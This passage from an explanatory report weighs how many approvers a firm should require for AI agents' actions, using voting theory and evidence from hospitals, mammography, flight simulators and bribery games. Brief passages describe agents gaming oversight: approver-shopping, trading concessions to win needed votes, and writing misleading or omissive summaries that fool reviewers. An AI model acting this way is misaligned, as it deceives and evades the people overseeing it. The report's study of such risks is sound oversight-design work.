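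Buchanan and Tullock count these losses as part of decision cost, which includes the value of bargains that never happen. They also accept that failing to take a useful joint action is a cost to those who would have gained from it. The objection therefore applies mainly to a firm that leaves such losses out of its table. Suppose the decision costs in the table cover only time and bargaining, and that blocking useful actions adds 0, 5, 15, 40 and 80 as the threshold rises from one to five. The totals become 105, 65, 70, 120 and 215, so two approvals now have the lowest total instead of three.

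Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, goes further and, according to Dougherty and colleagues, would judge thresholds by the Kaldor–Hicks criterion. By this standard, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. Blocking such a change is therefore a loss, as is passing a change that does more harm than good. The weakness of the standard is that the losers may never receive compensation.

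If missing a wanted action is as bad as suffering an unwanted one, the best threshold is a simple majority. This result goes back to Rae's *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969). If five people are each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, a given person gets the result she did not want 31% of the time under a 3-of-5 rule, 37.5% under 4-of-5 and 47% under 5-of-5.

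The two losses are seldom equal, though. If an unwanted action hurts a person more than one and a half times as much as a missed one, the best rule for these five people becomes 4-of-5. If it hurts more than four times as much, the best rule is 5-of-5. For an approver who fears losing irreplaceable records and would gain only a small saving on storage, the ratio could easily be above four.

### When the cheapest number is at one end

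In the worked example, each extra approval reduces external cost by less than the one before and adds more decision cost, so the total falls and then rises. Nguyen (2024) points out in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that neither pattern is guaranteed. External cost may stay high until almost everyone must agree, as Buchanan and Tullock expect for decisions about property. Decision cost may level off, because people are easier to persuade once they know their colleagues have agreed.

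Suppose external cost is 100, 95, 85, 65 and 0 as the threshold rises from one to five, and decision cost is 5, 40, 60, 72 and 80. The totals are 105, 135, 145, 137 and 80, so requiring all five approvals gives the lowest total. If every decision cost were 50% higher, the totals would be 107.5, 155, 175, 173 and 120, and requiring one approval would give the lowest. A fairly small error in the estimates could therefore switch the firm's choice between five approvals and one, and the compromise of three would be the worst choice in both cases.

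A firm that added approvers one at a time and stopped when the total rose would stop at the wrong number here. With a pool of five, it can calculate all five totals instead. Nguyen also shows that several thresholds, or even all of them, can tie for the lowest total. The firm then needs another reason to choose one.

External cost can even rise with the threshold. Dougherty and colleagues simulated votes by 100 people on a series of proposals, each of which was better for half of them and worse for the other half. With a threshold of up to about 40, the first and mildest proposal passed. With a threshold between 40 and 50, that proposal failed and a later one passed, which did more harm to the losing half. Similarly, an agent that keeps revising a rejected plan could win the last approvals it needs by giving more to those approvers at the expense of colleagues whose approval it doesn't need.

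### Waiting for a better proposal

Rejecting a proposal does less harm if a better one will soon follow. Dougherty and colleagues also simulated proposals that got better for everyone each round, with a small penalty for every round of discussion. When the proposals improved quickly, the best threshold for a typical member was 95 out of 100. When the improvements shrank each round, it was 82. For members of the group that started out worst off, the best thresholds were slightly higher, at 99 and 88. Making the penalty ten times as large lowered the best threshold a great deal.

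AI agents can redraft a plan in minutes, which is a reason to set a higher threshold. But somebody still has to read each new draft, and a faster agent doesn't shorten that reading time.

Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, derive the best threshold from the same conflict between delay and bad proposals. A committee sees one proposal at a time and can only accept it or wait for another. Each proposal gives every member a common gain, x, plus a personal gain or loss, θ, which averages zero. A member votes yes if

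x + θ > δv,

where v is what she expects to get if the committee keeps looking, and δ (slightly below 1) is the weight she gives to the next round relative to this one.

In a large committee of patient members, the best threshold is the share of members whose θ is positive, meaning those who gain more than the average from a typical proposal. At that threshold the deciding voter's gain is close to the average, so the committee accepts about what an average member would. If the threshold is higher, the deciding voter gains less than average and the committee waits too long. A lower threshold lets poor proposals pass, because the deciding voter gains more than average and members even vote for poor proposals for fear that others will pass something worse.

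If members are equally likely to gain more or less than the average, the best threshold is one half. In one of Compte and Jehiel's examples, x ranges evenly from −1 to 3 and θ from −1 to 1. A member can then expect to gain 3 under a one-half rule, 2.5 under a three-quarters rule and 2 under unanimity.

The result changes when harm falls on a few people. If a typical proposal leaves 80% of members slightly better off than average and 20% much worse off, the best threshold is about 80%. Many things an agent might propose are like this, such as a change that saves every department a little work but wrecks one department's system.

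In Compte and Jehiel's first model, unanimity is best when members are patient enough relative to the size of the committee, and a firm with five approvers may well be in that position. Unanimity is also best in their second model, where members can divide the benefit of each proposal however they like. Approvers who can only accept or reject what an agent sends them are closer to the first model, and those who can amend it or trade favours are closer to the second. But everyone in the second model knows what the others want, and Piazolo and Vanberg's results suggest that unanimity loses much of its advantage when approvers can hide how much they object.

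### When the approvers do not bear the harm

Unanimity reduces external cost to zero only if the group includes everyone whom the decision could harm. Approvers of AI actions are often a different set of people. Suppose an agent proposes to keep customer data for longer. Each of the five departments would gain $10,000, and customers could expect to lose $200,000 through theft and misuse. All five department heads might approve this without making any mistake about their own interests. (Approvers who misjudge an action are a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

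In the worked example, suppose that half of the original external cost of 100 falls on customers, and that adding department heads does nothing to reduce that half. For one to five approvals, external cost is then 100, 72.5, 60, 55 and 52.5, and total cost is 105, 87.5, 95, 125 and 182.5. The cheapest number of approvals falls from three to two because each added department head now provides less protection, but the lowest total cost rises from 55 to 87.5. A low number from this method can therefore be a sign that the firm has chosen the wrong people.

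Real approvers are not this selfish. Many will refuse to harm customers because their conscience forbids it or because they fear a lawsuit or bad publicity. The firm has to estimate how much of the harm approvers take into account, and it should not assume they consider all of it.

*The Costs of Decision-Making* recommends expanding the group as long as doing so prevents more harm to outsiders than it adds to the cost of reaching agreement. For example, a customer representative should be an approver if she would prevent $30,000 of harm a year and add $10,000 to decision cost.

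But putting her in the pool may achieve nothing, because under a 3-of-5 rule, three of the other four can approve an action without her. The firm would have to require her approval specifically, and then she could hold out, since nobody could replace her. Requiring approval from any one of three customer representatives could reduce that problem, but an agent could then look for the most lenient one. A representative also bears only a tiny part of the customers' losses, so she needs some other reason to protect them, such as needing their support to keep her job.

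Some of the people at risk cannot take part because there are too many of them or because nobody knows who they are, as with the historians who might one day need the firm's records. Buchanan and Tullock suggest other ways to reduce external cost, which can partly replace a stricter threshold. One is to make those who benefit from a decision pay for it. If each department had to cover the losses its agents caused to customers, its head would have a reason to refuse the data proposal even under a 1-of-1 rule. Another is to make decisions apply equally to everyone. Department heads might hesitate to keep customer data for longer if the same rule covered their personal files.

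Their theory gives little reason to expect a firm's managers to adopt such measures unprompted. It relies on people choosing a rule before they know which side of it they will be on, and Buchanan and Tullock accept that it does not work where one group already knows it will hold power. Managers know that they, not the customers, will be the approvers. If they count only their own costs, they will choose the threshold that minimizes those costs, unless a law or contract makes them bear the customers' losses too.

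## How does each extra approver change the two kinds of error?

A higher threshold reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals, and enlarging the pool of approvers without raising the threshold does the reverse. A firm that raises both together can reduce both kinds of error, but only to the extent that its approvers make different mistakes. For most of this section, the approvers all want what is best for the firm and err only by misjudging an action.

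### The formula

The standard model comes from the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. Every proposal is either good or bad. No approver can tell for certain which it is, but each is more likely to approve a good one. They judge separately and report only a yes or a no. If each says yes with probability p, the chance that a k-of-n rule lets an action through is

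P(k, n, p) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j people approve. The firm works out the sum twice, once with the p for good actions and once with the p for bad ones.

Suppose each approver approves 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. These figures are invented; the next section reports how real approvers perform. Under a 2-of-3 rule, all three people approve a bad action 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and exactly two approve it 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), so 10.4% of bad actions pass.

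| Rule | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| 1-of-3 | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| 5-of-5 | 59.0% | 0.03% |
| 2-of-10 | over 99.9% | 62.4% |
| 6-of-10 | 99.8% | 0.6% |

A 2-of-3 rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single approver. A 3-of-3 rule stops nearly all the bad actions but blocks more than a quarter of the good ones.

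### How harmful must a mistake be?

The best threshold depends on how common bad proposals are and how much they cost. Let g be the share of proposals that are good, B the benefit of a good action and H the harm from a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz combine these in one number:

β = ((1 − g) × H) / (g × B).

If β is 1, approving everything unchecked would break even. Above 1 it would lose money. The best threshold is the one with the highest value of

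(share of good actions that pass) − β × (share of bad actions that pass).

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 blocks another 24.3% of good actions and another 9.6% of bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 24.3/9.6, or about 2.5. If 99% of the agents' proposals are good, the harm from a bad action must be at least about 250 times the benefit of a good one. For example, a deletion that saves $1,000 in storage would justify 3-of-3 only if it put records worth at least about $250,000 at risk. With the same share of good proposals, 1-of-3 is the best of the three rules when the harm is less than about 7 times the benefit.

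Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, reaches the same answer more intuitively. The best threshold is the smallest number of approvals at which the firm should expect to gain from going ahead. In the example, the odds that a proposal is good start at 99 to 1. Each approval multiplies the odds by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), and each refusal divides them by 8 (0.8/0.1). Two approvals and one refusal leave odds of about 250 to 1, so going ahead is worthwhile if the harm is less than about 250 times the benefit. One approval and two refusals leave odds of about 7 to 1.

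Three approvals raise the odds to about 9,000 to 1. If the harm is more than 9,000 times the benefit, even unanimous approval from these three people is not enough evidence, and the firm should refuse the action or find a better way to check it.

Turning one refusal into an approval multiplies the odds by 36 (4.5 × 8). So for any pool of such approvers, requiring one more approval is justified only if the action is 36 times as harmful relative to its benefit. A firm that requires another approval each time the possible harm doubles will soon be far too strict.

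By the same reasoning, if the agents improve so that 99.9% of proposals are good instead of 99%, unanimity among three is worth requiring only when the harm is at least about 2,500 times the benefit. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, the best threshold is higher when the proposals are worse. In practice, g is hard to estimate. A firm that finds out about only some of the bad proposals would have to examine thousands of proposals to distinguish a rate of one bad proposal in 100 from one in 1,000 with any confidence.

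The best threshold also depends on which kind of mistake the approvers tend to make. Suppose each approves 99% of good actions but also 80% of bad ones, perhaps because most requests are harmless and they have stopped reading closely. Under 2-of-3, 89.6% of bad actions pass, and under 3-of-3, 51.2% do. Since requiring the third signature blocks few good actions, unanimity becomes the best rule once the harm is about 8 times the benefit, rather than 250 times. If each approver instead approves 99% of good actions and only 2% of bad ones, 2-of-3 stays the better rule until the harm is about 2,500 times the benefit. Strict thresholds are most useful when approvers are lenient, although three lenient approvers who must all agree still stop far fewer bad actions than one careful person.

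### A larger pool

If a firm keeps requiring two approvals but enlarges the pool of approvers from three people to ten, and all ten review each request, the share of bad actions that pass rises from 10.4% to 62.4%. Requiring six approvals from the ten lowers it to 0.6%.

Sah and Stiglitz show that the best threshold rises with the size of the pool, but by less than one approval for each person added. If approvers are as likely to refuse a good action as to approve a bad one, the threshold rises by one approval for every two people added. The approvers in the example are more likely to approve a bad action than to refuse a good one, so their threshold should rise a little faster, by about 0.58 per person.

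Increasing both the number of approvers and the number of approvals required can be much better than requiring unanimity from a small group. A 4-of-5 rule lets through slightly fewer bad actions than 3-of-3 (0.7% against 0.8%) and far more good ones (91.9% against 72.9%). A good action can still pass under 4-of-5 after one mistaken refusal, which would block it under 3-of-3.

The 4-of-5 rule requires two more reviews per request than the 3-of-3 rule. Suppose a good action brings the firm $1,000, a bad one costs it $1 million, and 99% of proposals are good. Before paying the reviewers, the firm earns an average of $642 per proposal under the 3-of-3 rule and $842 under the 4-of-5 rule. The two extra reviews are therefore worthwhile if together they cost less than $200. According to Sah and Stiglitz, when reviewers become more expensive, the firm should reduce both the pool and the threshold,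 and the pool by more.

If reviews were free and mistakes independent, a firm could reach near-perfect decisions by adding people, as long as the threshold stayed between 20% and 90% of the pool. Sah and Stiglitz think no organisation does this because of the cost of reviewing. Shared mistakes are another reason, and spending more on reviews would not remove them.

### All at once or one after another

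Approvers may review a request all at the same time or one after another. Sah and Stiglitz call a sequential arrangement a hierarchy if every person must approve, so the first refusal ends the review. They call it a polyarchy if one approval is enough, so the request moves to the next person only after a refusal. With three approvers, a hierarchy passes the same shares of good and bad actions as a 3-of-3 rule, and a polyarchy passes the same shares as a 1-of-3 rule, but both require fewer reviews.

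With three approvers reviewing in sequence and 99% good proposals, the hierarchy needs an average of 2.7 reviews instead of 3. The reduction is small because most proposals are good and therefore reach most of the approvers. The polyarchy needs only 1.1 reviews, and a 2-of-3 rule that stops as soon as two people agree to approve or reject needs about 2.2. However, reviewing in sequence usually takes longer than having everyone review at once.

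In Sah's version of the polyarchy, a reviewer does not know whether someone else has already refused the proposal. An agent creates this situation by taking a request from one approver to the next until somebody says yes. One refusal reduces the odds that the action is good from 99 to 1 to about 12 to 1, so the second approver sees a bad action 7.5% of the time instead of 1%. If she does not know about the refusal, she has no reason to look harder than usual. A firm with a low threshold should therefore make earlier refusals visible, even though this makes the second opinion less independent.

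### How strict each approver decides to be

So far, each approver's rates have stayed at 90% and 20% whatever the rule, but real people may adjust theirs. Sah notes that someone whose approval is enough on its own should demand more evidence than someone whose approval is one of several required. A firm can therefore make its decisions stricter by requiring more approvers or by asking each one to demand more evidence.

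Koh (2004), in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*, considers an organisation that can choose every part of its approval rule, including the size of the pool, the threshold and the standard each approver applies. If every approver costs money, only two rules can be best. Requiring everyone to approve is best for proposals that would lose money on average if nobody checked them, and requiring a single approval is best for those that would make money on average. In-between rules such as 2-of-3 are useful only because firms cannot set people's standards precisely. Most firms can tell an approver to be careful, but can hardly tell her to approve exactly 12% of bad actions.

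Approvers may also check less carefully because others are checking too. Under a 2-of-3 rule, this quickly cancels the benefit of adding approvers. If each person would approve 20% of bad actions when working alone but approves 29% when two colleagues are also checking, the group lets through about 20%, the same as one person alone. If each approves 40%, the group lets through 35%.

### When approvers make the same mistakes

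If an agent's summary leaves out that an archive holds the only copy of some records, everyone who relies on that summary may make the same mistake. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend Sah and Stiglitz's model to such cases and measure how often voters fail together. The mathematics applies to both human and AI voters, but their voters are AI systems, so the measurements don't show how often human approvers fail together.

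In the model, each voter forms a hidden score for a case and approves if the score is good enough. Part of the score comes from a factor common to all voters, and the rest comes from that voter alone. The correlation, ρ, is the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from the common factor. When ρ is 0 the voters err independently, and as it approaches 1 the group behaves like one voter.

Adding voters averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared part untouched. If each voter judges correctly with probability a (above one half), a majority of an endlessly large group still errs with probability

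Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For approvers who each reject 80% of bad actions, a correlation of 0.6 gives 13.9%. One approver would let through 20% of bad actions, and a majority vote among thousands would still let through nearly 14%.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, a mathematical solution was right, a short program worked, and an answer was true or a common misconception. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, but varied widely from pair to pair. Over most of that range, a majority vote among an unlimited number of voters, each 80% accurate, would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as a single voter.

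Asking the same model again hardly helped. The typical correlation between repeated answers was almost 1, and taking the majority of three answers reduced the average loss by only 0.001. A firm that adds an AI reviewer to its human approvers would therefore gain little by running that reviewer three times.

The following table applies a correlation of 0.6 to the firm's approvers, who still approve 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones.

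| Rule | Good actions that pass: independent | Good: correlation 0.6 | Bad actions that pass: independent | Bad: correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 48.8% | 36.6% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 92.7% | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 4-of-5 | 91.9% | 87.2% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

When approvers' votes overlap, the strict rules lose the most protection against bad actions. Eight times as many bad actions pass under 3-of-3, and more than twelve times as many under 4-of-5. As a result, 4-of-5 lets through more bad actions than 3-of-3 and no longer beats it on both kinds of error. The 2-of-3 rule is the best of the three-person rules only when the harm is between about 26 and 122 times the benefit, instead of between 7 and 250. This range narrows because overlapping votes carry less evidence, so the firm should give less weight to a split vote and more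 to the consequences of a mistake. Even three approvals now justify an action only if the harm is below about 1,200 times the benefit.

Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates and the correlations between errors from half of the items, used them to choose a threshold for each group of voters, and tested those thresholds on the other half. They measured loss as 100 times the sum of the share of good items refused and β times the share of bad items approved. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold to suit β, while assuming independent errors, reduced it to 52.50, and also allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.77.

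About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from weighing the two kinds of error properly, which a firm can attempt with rough estimates. To get the remaining fifth, a firm needs past decisions whose right answers are known, and few firms will have them. But the test only covered values of β from 0.25 to 4. Correlation may matter more for very harmful actions, where a firm depends on several people all being right.

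Li and Hai also give a nine-voter example in which eight approvals are better evidence than nine. This can happen when voters' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, because unanimous approval can then be a sign that something has fooled them all. An agent that wrote a persuasive but misleading request could produce this pattern. In their data, though, the average correlations for good and bad items were nearly equal, so a firm has no reason yet to treat unanimous approval as suspicious in general.

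Giving approvers different sources of information probably helps more. For example, one could read the agent's request while another looks at the archive itself. Choosing approvers with different backgrounds may not be enough. Li and Hai controlled for ability and type of task, and found no clear evidence that models from the same family were more likely to fail together on bad items than models from different families.

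### When approvers think about each other's votes

An approver may also vote against her own judgement. Suppose she doubts a deletion under a 3-of-3 rule. Her refusal changes the outcome only if the other two approve, since otherwise the deletion fails anyway. She should therefore judge the deletion as if both had approved. For the approvers in the example, again assuming independent errors, the odds would then be 250 to 1 in favour of the deletion despite her doubts. If the harm is only 100 times the benefit, approving is the better choice.

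The others can reason in the same way, which makes their approvals less informative. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) analyse this problem in *Convicting the Innocent* for juries that must be unanimous to convict. They conclude that unanimity can make both kinds of error likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

In the firm's example, when the harm is 100 times the benefit and all three approvers must agree, each approves 15% of the actions she doubts, and none would gain by changing. As a result, 3.3% of bad actions pass, instead of the 0.8% that would pass if all three voted as they really thought. With five approvers who must all agree, 5.5% pass. With ten, 7.3% pass, compared with about one in ten million if all ten voted as they really thought.

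Sah and Stiglitz concluded that approvers would vote honestly under fairly mild conditions. But they compared honest voting only with voting against one's own judgement. They did not consider approving regardless of one's judgement, which is the option that undermines unanimity.

The damage depends on whether the threshold suits the action. In the example, an approver has reason to hide her doubts under 3-of-3 only when the harm is less than 250 times the benefit, which is also when 2-of-3 would be the better rule. Under 2-of-3, no approver has reason to hide her view when the harm is between 7 and 250 times the benefit. So approvers who share the firm's aims are most likely to approve actions despite their doubts when the firm requires more approvals than the action warrants.

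People have voted this way in laboratory experiments. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people decide by majority or by unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information indicated innocence.

The groups' decisions fit the theory less well. In the working-paper version, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) report that groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicted. They explain the gap by allowing for voting errors. Such errors presumably reduce convictions under unanimity because a single mistaken vote to acquit can block one. For small groups, the experiment better supports the claim that unanimity makes people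 vote less honestly than the claim that it fails to protect against wrong approvals.

Discussion may solve much of the problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication among jurors, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the model. It finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. In the firm, an approver with doubts could tell the other two before anyone votes. All three would then know that opinion is divided two to one, and they could all approve if the harm is less than 250 times the benefit. A 3-of-3 rule would work like 2-of-3 for ordinary actions but remain strict for very harmful ones. This depends on the approvers wanting the same thing and speaking frankly, which is less likely if one manages the others.

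### A refusal that does not block

Under unanimity, an approver may vote no because she has a mild doubt that she would drop if her colleagues were confident, or because she knows the action would be unacceptable. Either vote blocks the action. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue for separating the two by using majority rule with an explicit veto. An action goes ahead if enough people approve and nobody vetoes it, and an ordinary no is simply not counted as an approval.

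Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* gives an example with three people and a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad for all of them. Each receives a private hint that is right two-thirds of the time. If two hints are favourable and one is not, the reform is good with probability two-thirds, so even the person with the bad hint would want it to pass. If everyone votes according to her own hint, a good reform passes 74% of the time under majority rule but only 30% under unanimity. (A bad one passes 26% and 4% of the time.)

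Majority rule alone would not protect a member who would lose from the reform even if it were good for the others. A veto lets her block it, while a member who has only received a bad hint can vote no without blocking it. Bouton and colleagues prove that rules of this kind leave every voter at least as well off as the usual unanimity rules, judged before the voters receive their private information. In a World Economic Forum article (2015), they report laboratory experiments that strongly support a close relative of the rule, unanimity with "constructive abstention", over plain unanimity.

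A veto can also help approvers who all want the same thing, if they sometimes have conclusive evidence. Suppose that when an action is bad, each approver approves it 20% of the time, as before, has doubts 50% of the time, and finds proof of harm 30% of the time. If approvers can veto only with proof, a 2-of-3 rule with a veto lets through 6.8% of bad actions instead of 10.4%, and still passes 97.2% of good ones. For example, a lawyer who knows that a court has ordered the firm to keep certain records can stop their deletion even if two colleagues have approved it.

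The rule works less well if approvers veto too freely. If each approver also vetoes 1% of good actions by mistake, the share of good actions that pass falls to 94.8%, and the veto is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 67 times the benefit. Approvers are more tempted to veto when bad news seems more reliable, and Mapping Ignorance notes that voters in the model start to veto once it seems reliable enough. An approver who fears blame may veto on much less reliable news. A firm could discourage this by requiring a written reason for each veto, or two vetoes to block an action.

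An explicit veto also lets each approver again demand favours in exchange for her consent, as she could under 3-of-3. This is harder if the firm accepts a veto only on stated grounds that someone else can check, such as a court order.

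## Do several human approvers catch more than one?

Two approvers usually catch more problems than one does, but the gain is much smaller than the formula for independent approvers predicts, and in some settings there is none. The second person often knows the first one's answer before she checks, or checks less carefully because somebody else is checking too. If both rely on the same automated summary, both can miss what it leaves out. Requiring several people to approve an AI agent's action is still new, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, flight simulators and laboratory games about bribery.

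### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it. This is in effect a 2-of-2 rule, since either nurse can stop the dose. At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then looked for errors, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

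Hospital rules required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they did the check and 71 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

The policy required the two nurses to work separately, without telling each other the drug or the dose. They did this for only 36 doses. For 92.5% of the doses that needed a check, the first nurse primed the second by telling her something about what she should find. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses follow or ignore these policies, explains that primed checks tend to confirm what the first nurse expects. The Sydney figures are therefore good evidence that primed checks achieve little, but they show almost nothing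 about independent checks. The checks still took 6.4 minutes each, or about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses did one for 416 of them. Errors were less common among these doses with a check (29 per 100) than without one (37 per 100). Nurses with under two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, so nurses may have asked when they were unsure about a dose. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in other ways, and observation alone cannot separate the two explanations.

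A randomised trial reported in 2026 directly tested independent checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations with errors planted in some of the medicines. For part of each session, one nurse checked each dose, and for part, both nurses checked it separately. The last column of the table is a calculation of what two nurses would have caught if their mistakes had been independent.

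| Nurses | Errors caught by one | Errors caught by two | Two, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, the second nurse caught about a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed, whereas an independent second nurse would have caught two-thirds. Experienced nurses came close to two-thirds. Less experienced nurses gained nothing from a second nurse, and their apparent drop from 73% to 67% is small enough to be due to chance.

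In the previous section's model, a correlation of about 0.7 between the two nurses' judgements would produce the overall result. But some of the shortfall came from nurses making less effort when someone else was also checking, which psychologists call social loafing. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A related problem is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less answerable for the result because others share the responsibility. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists it among the standard objections to double-checking.

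PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, an article for hospital managers, takes a more favourable view of the hospital evidence. It points out that the better studies favour a second check and recommends using one selectively. One of those studies, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), tested 43 pairs of nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found planted errors, compared with two of the 22 told to single-check. The double-checking pairs did better, though with so few pairs the difference could be partly luck, and two-thirds of them still missed the errors.

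A firm without its own data could use the 2026 result as a starting guess. If one approver lets through 20% of bad actions, adding a second who checks separately would reduce that to about 13%. It would fall to 4% if the two approvers' errors were independent.

### Second readers where the risk is highest

Breast screening offers a better record of two people judging the same case, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. Two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram, but *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of only about 70% in Germany's two-reader programme.

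The Swedish MASAI trial compared standard double reading with a system in which a software score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The software scored mammograms from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

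In the final results, which cover almost 106,000 women, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are the most important ones to prevent, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that screening with AI was not more than 20% worse on this measure, which was what the trial was designed to test.

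MASAI simultaneously changed the number of readers, which cases got a second reader and what information readers saw, so it does not show that one reader is as good as two. It does show that an organisation can cut its human reviews substantially without losing accuracy if it keeps the second person for the riskiest cases and adds a different kind of check. Similarly, in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by about 4%, with a plausible range from no change to 9% more.

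A firm should be careful about copying this design for AI agents. Developers can test screening software against thousands of known cancers, while few firms have a comparable record of harmful requests. An agent also writes the request that the reviewer reads, so it could make a harmful action look harmless, which a tumour can't do. If the reviewer is another language model, it may well make the same mistakes as the agent, as Li and Hai's measurements in the previous section suggest.

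### Two people and one machine

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. An approver who reads an agent's own account of its plan is exposed to this bias, and a second approver who reads the same account may not help.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two experiments on the problem. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft and had to respond whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. An automated aid gave alerts for most of these events, with instructions on how to respond. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

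In the first experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid. The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid gave more correct responses (about 89, against 84). Such an aid can raise average performance while making people worse at noticing the cases it gets wrong.

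The second experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. On average, these crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a busy colleague who is supposed to monitor the work than about an approver whose approval is required. Ninety-six crews may also have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

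Telling students that they must verify each instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't help them catch events that the aid failed to report.

The same could happen in the previous section's example, where the summary omits that an archive holds the only copy of some records. Being able to check the archive might not help the approvers, since the students also had accurate gauges in front of them. An omission is more dangerous than a wrong instruction because nothing in the request gives any approver a reason to check.

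People often suggest making approvers accountable, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not it had been imposed, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this link only afterwards, so it may just mean that careful pilots also take their responsibilities seriously. A signature on an approval form is closer to imposed accountability than to a personal sense of it.

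### Two officials and one bribe

Some approval rules exist to stop dishonesty as well as mistakes. The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to take part in a decision, on the theory that a briber would then have to corrupt both.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 people playing for money. One player offered a bribe to an official, who could refuse it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favour. Returning the favour cost the official a little and harmed outsiders by more than the briber and the official gained together. Players kept the same partners for ten rounds. In some groups, two officials decided jointly. If they disagreed, they voted again, and then had a minute to exchange messages. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

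With a single official, 25% of corrupt deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If the two had each been willing 25% of the time, independently, about 6% would have succeeded. Schikora concludes from the officials' messages and choices that talking helped them see how returning favours would keep the bribes coming, and that arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the harm.

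In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found more corruption among students in China and Germany when groups decided. But in *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side and found no effect in a single round and fewer bribes over repeated rounds.

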